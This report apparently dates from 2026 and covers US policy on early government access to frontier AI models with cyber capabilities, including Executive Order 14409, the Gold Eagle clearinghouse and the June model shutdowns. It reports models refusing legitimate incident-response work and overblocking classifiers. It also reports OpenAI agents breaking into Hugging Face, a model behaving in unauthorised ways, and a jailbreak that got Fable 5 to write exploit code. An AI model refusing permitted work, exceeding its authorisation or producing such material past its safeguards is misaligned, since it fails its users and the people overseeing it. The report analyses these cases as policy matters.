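The companies' statement describes reports and consultations but doesn't mention giving the government the models. For cryptography, the government may need only the findings. A mathematician who understands a weakness can judge its consequences without the model that helped find it, and a single result can apply to every system that uses the method, whereas people have to look for ordinary software flaws program by program.

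Getting people to act is harder. Coordinated disclosure depends on a vendor who can write a patch, but a mathematical method has no single vendor. Millions of organisations use it, too many to share a secret with, so the government had to ask them to do costly work without explaining exactly why.

Google could apply more pressure than the government did. From 15 March 2027, its Chrome browser will show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate (the signed file that verifies the site's identity) depends on an issuer with a P-256 key, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*. Few shops or banks will want their customers to see that warning. Many certificates are affected. Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026) cites a count of 629.3 million certificates issued in November, of which 27.5% came from issuers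 using P-256 keys. This count is of certificates rather than websites and covers only one month.

This is still only an interim step. No publicly trusted issuer offers post-quantum certificates yet, so for now the replacement certificates can use another conventional method, such as RSA. Google expects post-quantum certificates to become available very early in 2027, and in March 2026 it set 2029 as the target for its whole migration.

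Browsers cannot put similar pressure on a water company that runs old controllers. The NSA advises isolating and monitoring systems that cannot be fixed at once, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. The government has promised infrastructure providers the information and capabilities they need to upgrade, but its joint statement gave no technical requirements or timetable, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

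Most of the advice repeated what CISA, the NSA and NIST had said in August 2023, when they urged organisations to draw up a migration plan, list where they use cryptography, assess the risks and talk to their suppliers (CISA, 2023). Many did not, and ITPro cites a report that only 27% of companies were on course to have the necessary protections in time. The December warning gave them a reason to hurry, but a utility without an inventory of its cryptography still has to start by making one.

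### Can anyone check a secret warning?

Critics can fairly object that the public has to take all this on trust. The companies that found the weaknesses also helped assess how serious they were, and the NSA, which might prefer to keep some weaknesses for its own use, helped decide what to tell the public. Independent review matters because even a correct mathematical result may have little practical effect. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening the assumption behind a method does not necessarily break the method.

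Secrecy also causes practical problems. Mozilla has to decide whether to move parts of Firefox to stronger conventional methods first or go straight to post-quantum ones, and knowing which methods are weak would help it choose. Secrecy can also let rumours spread. In the days before Anthropic published its lattice papers, Elon Musk said he had heard that an AI laboratory had cracked 2,048-bit RSA. Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, later asked why people like him had been left to reassure the public that cryptocurrencies were safe.

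The argument for withholding a working method is that publishing it would give it to attackers years before most organisations could protect themselves. Anthropic could publish the lattice papers because they were harmless in practice. Operators also don't need the details for their main decision, since the advice is to adopt the post-quantum standards whichever older method is weak. This is a good argument for withholding the method of attack, but a weaker one for withholding any independent judgement of the danger.

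Anthropic showed drafts of the lattice papers to outside cryptographers, and the review group published its own assessment on the day the papers came out. As a compromise, cryptographers could examine secret findings under similar terms and report only how serious they are. The review group has also asked AI companies to share which systems they tried to break, which ones resisted and how much effort they spent, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Members of Congress could check the government's account in private, and two of them asked for a classified briefing hours before the lattice papers appeared.

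But even a small group of readers can reveal something by accident. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's main lattice paper, posted a cryptographic fingerprint of its title. By the next morning somebody had worked out the title from it. That did no damage, but a hostile state could use a hint about the secret findings to decide where to look.

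Even if the laboratories disclose nothing, their findings might not stay secret for long, because they could be stolen. Newsbomb's *OpenAI και Anthropic εντόπισαν αδυναμίες στην κρυπτογράφηση του Διαδικτύου μέσω της ΑΙ* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that placed both companies at about level 3 of 5 on a security scale from RAND, a US research institute, meaning they can handle ordinary attacks but remain vulnerable to sophisticated state espionage. Another laboratory may also find such weaknesses itself, since OpenAI and Anthropic each found some independently.

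## How does the United States arrange early access?

The testing agreements that the US government had signed by May 2026 did not help water companies or hospitals. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, is meant to fill that gap. Under the order, the NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to be covered, the government may get access to those models first, and selected outside organisations get access next. The order leaves most of the details to later documents, and by mid-October the White House had not published the most important of them.

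### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure what a model can do in cyber operations. They were to work partly through the NSA and CISA, and also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model.

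State laws in California, New York and Illinois instead define a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). A developer can calculate that number before training starts, but can't know whether a model will pass a secret capability threshold until officials tell it. However, a capability threshold also covers a small model that was trained with little computing but is good at hacking, and developers can't easily train a model to score well or badly on tests they haven't seen.

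The Director of the NSA makes the determination and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, because they don't take money from AI developers. But those centres hold Pentagon contracts, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at standing up to the agencies that fund them.

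A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The order requires terms covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and permitted use, but does not specify them.

The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. Under the order, this step is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order includes no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for resolving disagreements between the two sides.

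Under section 3(c), none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Section 3 therefore lets a developer decline to take part and still release its model. Agencies keep their powers under other laws, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department applied to two Anthropic models on 12 June. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* uses those controls as part of its argument.

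Section 2 of the order gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, and to help state and local authorities and infrastructure operators get security tools. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of such operators. The tools may include covered frontier models "where appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets, and finds it unclear how agencies will pay for expanded services to states and localities.

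Also within 30 days, the Treasury had to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and any companies that volunteered. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which ones to fix first and coordinate how patches are distributed. Without coordination, two banks and a water company might all scan the same open-source library and send its one unpaid maintainer three reports of the same flaw, while another library goes unexamined.

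### Thirty days before what?

The order's text puts the government's 30-day window before a model's release to other trusted partners. Latham & Watkins pointed this out the day after the signing, adding that the government would therefore get a model earlier than a pre-public-release system would require. Many reports described the window only as coming before public release. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote on the day of the signing that the government could vet models for up to a month "before their public release".

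The order sets no length for the partner stage. A developer could give partners the model three months before the public gets it, or release it to both on the same day. In the second case, the power companies would get no head start, even though the government had its month of access.

Suppose the developer of an imaginary model gives the government the full 30 days of early access and then gives its trusted partners 60. A water utility is not a trusted partner, but the company that makes its pump controllers is. That company takes two weeks to find a serious flaw and another 90 days to write and test a patch. The 30 days come from the order, and the other figures are hypothetical.

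| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the utility gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The government receives the model | Nothing, unless federal staff find a flaw in its equipment and warn it |
| 31 March | Trusted partners receive the model | Nothing yet |
| 14 April | The controller's maker finds a serious flaw | Perhaps advice to isolate the controllers |
| 30 May | The developer releases the model generally | The chance to use the model, along with everyone else |
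| 13 July | The maker issues a patch | Its first repair, once it can shut the pumps down to install it |

In this example, the first patch arrives 44 days after general release. Attackers might not have the model's full abilities by then, since developers restrict what their public versions will do, but the utility would have gained little from the 90 days in which other people had the model. If the maker needed only 30 days for the patch, it would arrive on 14 May, 16 days before general release. Getting the patch from the maker a month faster would help this utility as much as an extra month of early access.

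Two other routes could help the utility sooner. Federal staff might find the flaw in March and report it through the clearinghouse, if they look at pump controllers and their agreement with the developer lets them share what they find. CISA might also arrange for the utility to use the model, but the order doesn't specify when that could happen. A utility without security staff would still need someone to run the model for it.

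### From 90 days to 30

A draft from May would have given the government a longer window. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models without the power to block them. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a leaked draft under which developers could voluntarily give the government access up to 90 days before wider release. CyberScoop also reported a voluntary 90-day period and said the draft would have helped testers in critical infrastructure get the models. SiliconANGLE (2026) instead reported "at least 90 days", which would have asked much more of developers.

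Trump was due to sign on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it. Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it" (The Washington Times, 2026). He also spoke of America's lead over China. Twelve days later he signed the version with 30 days.

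Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has disputed that the order shrank. He told senators on 3 June that the only change from the earlier draft was a shorter deadline for creating the clearinghouse, cut from 90 days to 30, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Senator Mark Warner replied that the draft he had seen was stronger than the signed order. Gizmodo's description of the draft it had also conflicts with Bessent's account, but several versions may have circulated, and Bessent may have meant a later one.

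The cut from 90 days to 30 may also be smaller than it looks, because the two periods may end at different events. In Gizmodo's draft, the 90 days ended at "wider release", while in the signed order the 30 days end at release to partners. If a developer gives the government access for 30 days and then gives its partners access for 60 more, the public still gets the model 90 days after the government does.

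The case for a short window is mostly about competition, because an unreleased model earns little while rivals keep improving. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models can handle was doubling every 4.7 months, so a 90-day wait would take up well over half a doubling period. This objection is weaker if officials can work with the model while the developer is still finishing its own tests, since the window then doesn't delay release, but stronger if the government wants the finished version.

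Those who want longer access point to the work that defenders have to do. The Foundation for American Innovation called the signed order a step forward but doubted that a voluntary 30-day framework would prepare agencies for attacks. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could prove too short to identify the risks. Thirty days looks adequate for testing, since AISI ran its November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, but it is too short for repairs. Under Anthropic's disclosure deadline of 90 days plus 45, a flaw found on the first day of the window could still be unfixed when the public gets the model. A 90-day window would not have prevented that either.

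Longer early access also gives people more time to steal the model. The Foundation for American Innovation wanted more access, but it cited reports that unauthorised users had already reached Mythos through an outside vendor's systems. It therefore proposed giving access first to vetted teams in a few agencies, rather than to the whole government.

### A separate track for soldiers and spies

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The order is largely about protecting systems, many of them civilian, while the memorandum covers the military and intelligence agencies and how quickly their staff can use AI in their own work.

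The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) aims for "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over any adversary. It directs agencies to work with industry so that national security staff get the most advanced frontier models "without delay". Its four headings are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that agencies should adopt new models quickly and from several vendors, which would make them less dependent on any one company. The Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the intelligence agencies and the NSA's AI Security Center are also to help developers secure their models and data centres.

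Much of this is meant to help national security staff catch up with the public. Small Wars Journal (2026) reads the instruction to close the gap between public models and the ones those staff can use as an admission that classification and procurement rules had left soldiers behind ordinary customers. If an analyst gets a model on a classified network six months after it went on sale, the memorandum would help by shortening that delay, but it does not create a second period of access before release.

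Both documents involve the NSA. Under the order, its director designates covered models, and the government may then use them before any partner does. Section 3 does not limit the government to defensive uses during those 30 days, but it calls for terms on use. A developer that doesn't want its unreleased model used for espionage would have to get that restriction into the terms. It would be negotiating with a large customer, and Crowell & Moring notes that the memorandum tells agency heads to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" is inconsistent with the administration's policy.

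### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse was due on 2 July, and the White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported that it is a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. A senior official told reporters that the clearinghouse would keep participants from duplicating work on the same vulnerabilities, and that engineers from industry and government would together "triage, prioritize and fix" the ones it confirmed. The White House declined to name the companies involved.

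According to the White House (2026), Gold Eagle was already receiving and prioritising vulnerabilities at launch, and could handle patching at a speed and scale "never seen before". The announcement gave no figures for flaws received or patches installed. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the promises overblown but said the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful, because AI finds flaws much faster than maintainers can fix them.

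SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle coordinates but can't order a company to fix anything. At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing disclosure work. A company would want to know all of this before deciding whether to report its own weaknesses. Latham & Watkins warned in June that the order does not shield such reports from freedom of information requests or from use in later enforcement against the company. The Congressional Research Service raised the risk that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. It also found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 budget year.

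It is less clear whether agencies finished the order's other 30-day tasks, which included CISA's directives and a search for grants that could support AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The Congressional Research Service listed them all on 9 July, a week after they were due, but did not report which ones were finished.

### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework for developers was due on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said it had been finished by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the final version with a larger group of invited companies but did not let them photograph it, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or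 heard about them.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, gives the fullest account. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one whose trained parameters are not released) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios in September that the definition amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean". The order's classified threshold was meant to provide a precise test, and officials may share it with developers at their discretion. But the companies still had questions about the definition a month after the meeting.

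During the government's 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. "Employees" would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework would also restrict companies' internal use of their unreleased models, which few earlier proposals did. The word could also refer to government employees, and Axios doesn't specify which group it means.

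Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to release as possible. The government learns more about what the public will get by testing a nearly finished model. But the developer then has less time to change anything, and the 30 days are more likely to delay the release.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are outside the framework, which states that it does not restrict them after release. The best-known ones come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to volunteer their models to Washington. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. American open-weight developers are divided, according to Nolan. They avoid the review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

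The framework should also explain which trusted partners get early access. Outsiders could not tell from the August accounts who these partners would be or whether allied governments could qualify. Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that companies still had questions about how to approach the government and who would review their models. The final text also had no process for publicly reporting incidents that unreleased models cause, although OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

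The White House has offered little defence of the secrecy. An official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". It is reasonable to hide the capability threshold, since publishing it would show adversaries which abilities the NSA takes seriously, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules for submitting a model or becoming a trusted partner. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune (2026) that keeping the framework private was "baffling". Semafor reported a worry in the industry that companies that were not at the meeting may not volunteer because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. The scheme depends on companies volunteering, and a hospital that hopes to become a trusted partner faces the same uncertainty.

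Officials had promised companies a public event about the framework in August. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026). The White House accord of 29 September adds voluntary promises by six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to put internal controls and audits on their frontier models, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. However, none of the milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concerns early access for the government or for infrastructure operators.

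## What happened when releases were held back in 2026?

The government first held back releases in June 2026, before the order's voluntary framework existed. The Commerce Department issued a directive that took two Anthropic models offline, and the administration asked OpenAI to limit a launch to government-approved customers. Later in the year, both companies held back models on their own initiative.

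### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. The US government and AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had also approved the release.

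At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

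Lutnick relied on export controls, which require a licence for sending sensitive technology abroad or sharing it with a foreign national at home. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets his department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. On 18 June, four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick that they understood his letter to be an "is informed" notice, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company without a general rule (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had skipped the public notice that the law requires before it labels a technology as emerging, and what evidence showed a risk of use by foreign military intelligence. Other specialists doubted that the law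 applied at all, because customers use these models over the internet without receiving a copy, and the regulations do not control remote access.

The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), officials reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

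On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for Anthropic's own foreign staff and a list of more than 100 approved US companies and federal agencies. His letter reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The wider group of Glasswing partners, some of them foreign, still had to wait for Mythos 5.

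### Was the shutdown justified?

The main reason given in Lutnick's letter was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The jailbreak heightened this concern because only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5. The administration also said that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* adds that officials worried that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. If it had, the danger was already real, but better safeguards on Fable would not have prevented that access.

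Some people thought Anthropic had brought this on itself. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". He thought there was "some truth" in the warning. A commentary in Lawfare advised companies to "just say yes" when asked to reassess their guardrails. After the Commerce Department settled the matter, its spokesman, Benno Kass, told Fortune (2026) that it had protected both American leadership in AI and national security in "just two weeks".

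Anthropic's safeguards use classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model produces. The classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets only slightly past them reaches nothing dangerous. In its defence, Anthropic said Amazon's method got no further than that. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7.

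The company ran those tests on its own product, but many outsiders took its side. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that "pretty much nobody" in the industry saw a factual basis for the shutdown (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

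Officials could answer that on 12 June they didn't know how far the bypass went and couldn't just take the company's word for it. That is a reasonable argument for suspending Fable while somebody checked, but a weaker one for cutting off Mythos 5, which only selected defenders could use. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical facts.

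The case also shows a limit of testing before release. Anthropic says that government testers, AISI and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, yet the shutdown over Amazon's method came three days after launch. Government testers might not have found the method even with a longer period of early access. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, so it might have found it earlier if partners had received the public version of the model, with its safeguards, before everyone else.

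### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI limited the initial release of its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the government's request, without a formal order. It had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities, and began on 26 June with a preview for a few trusted partners. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it had "shared" the participants' names with the government. Press accounts describe tighter control. AsiaOne reported that the administration had approved roughly 20 customers, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that it approved them one at a time. OpenAI mentioned no legal basis, but the request would have been hard to refuse two weeks after the government had shut down a rival's models.

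CAISI evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). Officials were concerned about the model's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI rated Sol below its "Critical" level because the model found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not put together a complete attack on its own. However, the company conceded that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. That uncertainty is a fair reason for a short review. Sol became publicly available on 9 July.

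Under the order, partners would have been chosen jointly. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that appointees were deciding company by company who got the model, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

### Holds that the developers chose

After rating GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, OpenAI released it in stages in September and limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group. A company that wanted help with accounting software could use the model while the hacking risk was still unresolved. Restricting a model by function depends on the same kind of safeguards that officials had doubted in Fable 5.

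On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The model had behaved in unauthorised ways, a problem that better checks on customers would not solve. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

In the latest case, Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for them. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to the release, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes two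 separate decisions. Anthropic postponed early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. It also paused releases until the classifiers improve, with no fixed end date. Amodei suggested that Congress could let the renamed CAISI decide when a training pause is warranted.

### Days on hold

The table also includes Claude Mythos Preview, because it shows what defenders can do with a model during a hold.

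| Release | Basis for the hold | Who had access meanwhile | Length in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's decision | At first, 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations | From 7 April; 63 days until Fable 5, a newer model with stronger safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Commerce Department directive under export control law | No customers | 12 to 26 June, 14 days, for approved US organisations; longer for others |
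| Claude Fable 5 | The same directive | No customers | 12 June to 1 July, 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Government request | About 20 approved customers | 26 June to 9 July, 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, strongest cyber functions only | OpenAI's decision | A small group | From September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's decision | No general users | From 28 September; GPT-6.2 followed in mid-November |
| Anthropic's new frontier models | Anthropic's decision | Limited staff use, for one model | Announced 30 November, no fixed end |

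The June holds lasted 13, 14 and 19 days, all well short of the order's 30 days, but those 30 days are a period in which the government has a model before any trusted partner does. Fable 5 was already on sale when the department stopped it, and about 20 customers used Sol while the government was still reviewing it. If the government had first seen Sol on 26 June and used the full 30 days, partners could have waited until 26 July, 17 days after the actual public launch.

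OpenAI had shown the government Sol's abilities before 26 June but did not say how long before. The 13 days therefore measure the delay to the public, and the government may have known about the model for longer. Fable's 19 days are also an incomplete measure, because the government had tested the model before its launch.

Developers' self-imposed holds have mostly been longer. This is some evidence that companies don't always release as early as they can, though each company decides what counts as good enough to resume.

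### What the delays achieved

The clearest link between a hold and repairs comes from Mythos Preview. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Mozilla patched 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious. These figures link access to flaws found and, in Mozilla's case, fixed, but they don't measure how much the delay helped. That depends on whether attackers with the same model would have found those flaws first.

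In June, most of the reported work was on safeguards. With the government's help, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong, so it is unclear how much the new one was needed. The company gives no count of software flaws fixed during the shutdown. OpenAI planned to use Sol's preview to test whether its safeguards stopped misuse without interfering with normal work, and it also reported no repairs.

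Repairs would have been difficult during the Anthropic shutdown, because defenders lost Mythos 5 along with everybody else. The directive did not affect Anthropic's other models, and according to IBTimes UK's headline, 200 firms kept access to a model with its cyber abilities intact, presumably Mythos Preview. A hold gives defenders a head start only if they can keep using the model while attackers cannot. The April arrangement allowed this, and Sol's preview may have allowed it for about 20 organisations, but the June directive cut off defenders and attackers alike.

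Anthropic and its partners also used the time to start drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would rate each jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's method would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. Officials could have used a scale like this to decide whether to act on 12 June, but the companies drafting it would have their own products judged by it.

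The government gained better access. Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, technical staff to help the evaluators, and computing power for government research. It also agreed to join the vulnerability clearinghouse. These promises cover much of what the order, issued ten days before the directive, had asked companies to offer voluntarily.

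### What they cost

Fable 5, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, was unavailable for 19 days. Neither company published a figure for lost sales. In July, Bove thought the threat of another shutdown could hinder Anthropic's planned stock market listing. The listing raised a record $81 billion in November, according to KTVU, so investors did not treat the threat as decisive.

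Anthropic's fix, a new classifier, also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Safeguards of this kind can hinder defenders when they urgently need help. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, it first tried commercial frontier models, but they refused because the evidence contained attack commands. The team used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, cites this case to argue that verified defenders should get full-strength tools. He is an executive at a military software company and acknowledges a commercial interest in the rules he proposes. He also points out that nobody measures how long an authorised American defender waits for the best available tool, which makes it hard to say how much any of these delays harmed security.

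OpenAI objected to Sol's limited release on similar grounds. It did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default, because the process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". It agreed this time because it thought a short preview was the surest way to a wide release, and because the government was still working out a repeatable process. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees much the same.

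OpenAI makes money from wide release, so its complaint is unsurprising, but its point about defenders has some force. If the new model is good at finding flaws, a list of about 20 customers leaves out most of the organisations with flaws to fix. But OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group in September and stopped GPT-6.1 altogether, so it evidently accepts staged access when it sets the terms. In June it objected to a list that the government controlled case by case, with no published rules.

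### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon was trying to stop using Anthropic's models while another part of the government was deciding who else could use them. Anthropic did not allow the military to use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Security Boulevard (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in January 2026 that every Pentagon AI contract permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, and in late February the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its contracts. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase out what they had already installed.

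The Pentagon worried that a model might refuse to cooperate during a military operation, leading to deaths. It had some evidence for this concern. Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). A commander who depends on a tool has good reason to want to know in advance what it will refuse to do. The Pentagon could have addressed that by buying from another company. The designation went further because it also affects contractors that use Claude in their military work.

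Hegseth had acted under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, rejected the designation under the first law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she found it was "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one under the second law, which covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that this law requires no hostile intent. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who did not think the law treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk.

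The government kept some access to Anthropic's models despite the ban. By mid-April the White House was negotiating to use Mythos Preview in federal agencies, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Three days later Axios reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was already using the model even though the agency is part of the Pentagon. Reuters could not immediately verify this report (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). Federal agencies were also among those that regained access to Mythos 5 in June. The government also kept using ClaudeGov, a version of Claude made for it, after the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

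This supports Anthropic's argument, since an agency would be unlikely to rely on a supplier it thought might sabotage it. It is weaker evidence against the Pentagon's worry about refusals, because a model that might refuse requests during a battle could still be very useful for finding software flaws.

The government's access is now legally uncertain. The Pentagon had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all activities involving Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. By mid-November Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Unless Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can order contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. A strictly enforced ban could also stop the NSA from buying the Anthropic models that its director has to judge under the order.

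## Who should get access next, at home and among allies?

Under Executive Order 14409, the developer and the government decide together who gets a dangerous new model after the government has seen it. The order gives them no criteria, so developers have written most of the rules themselves and have changed them several times since April 2026.

### Promote, manage or deny

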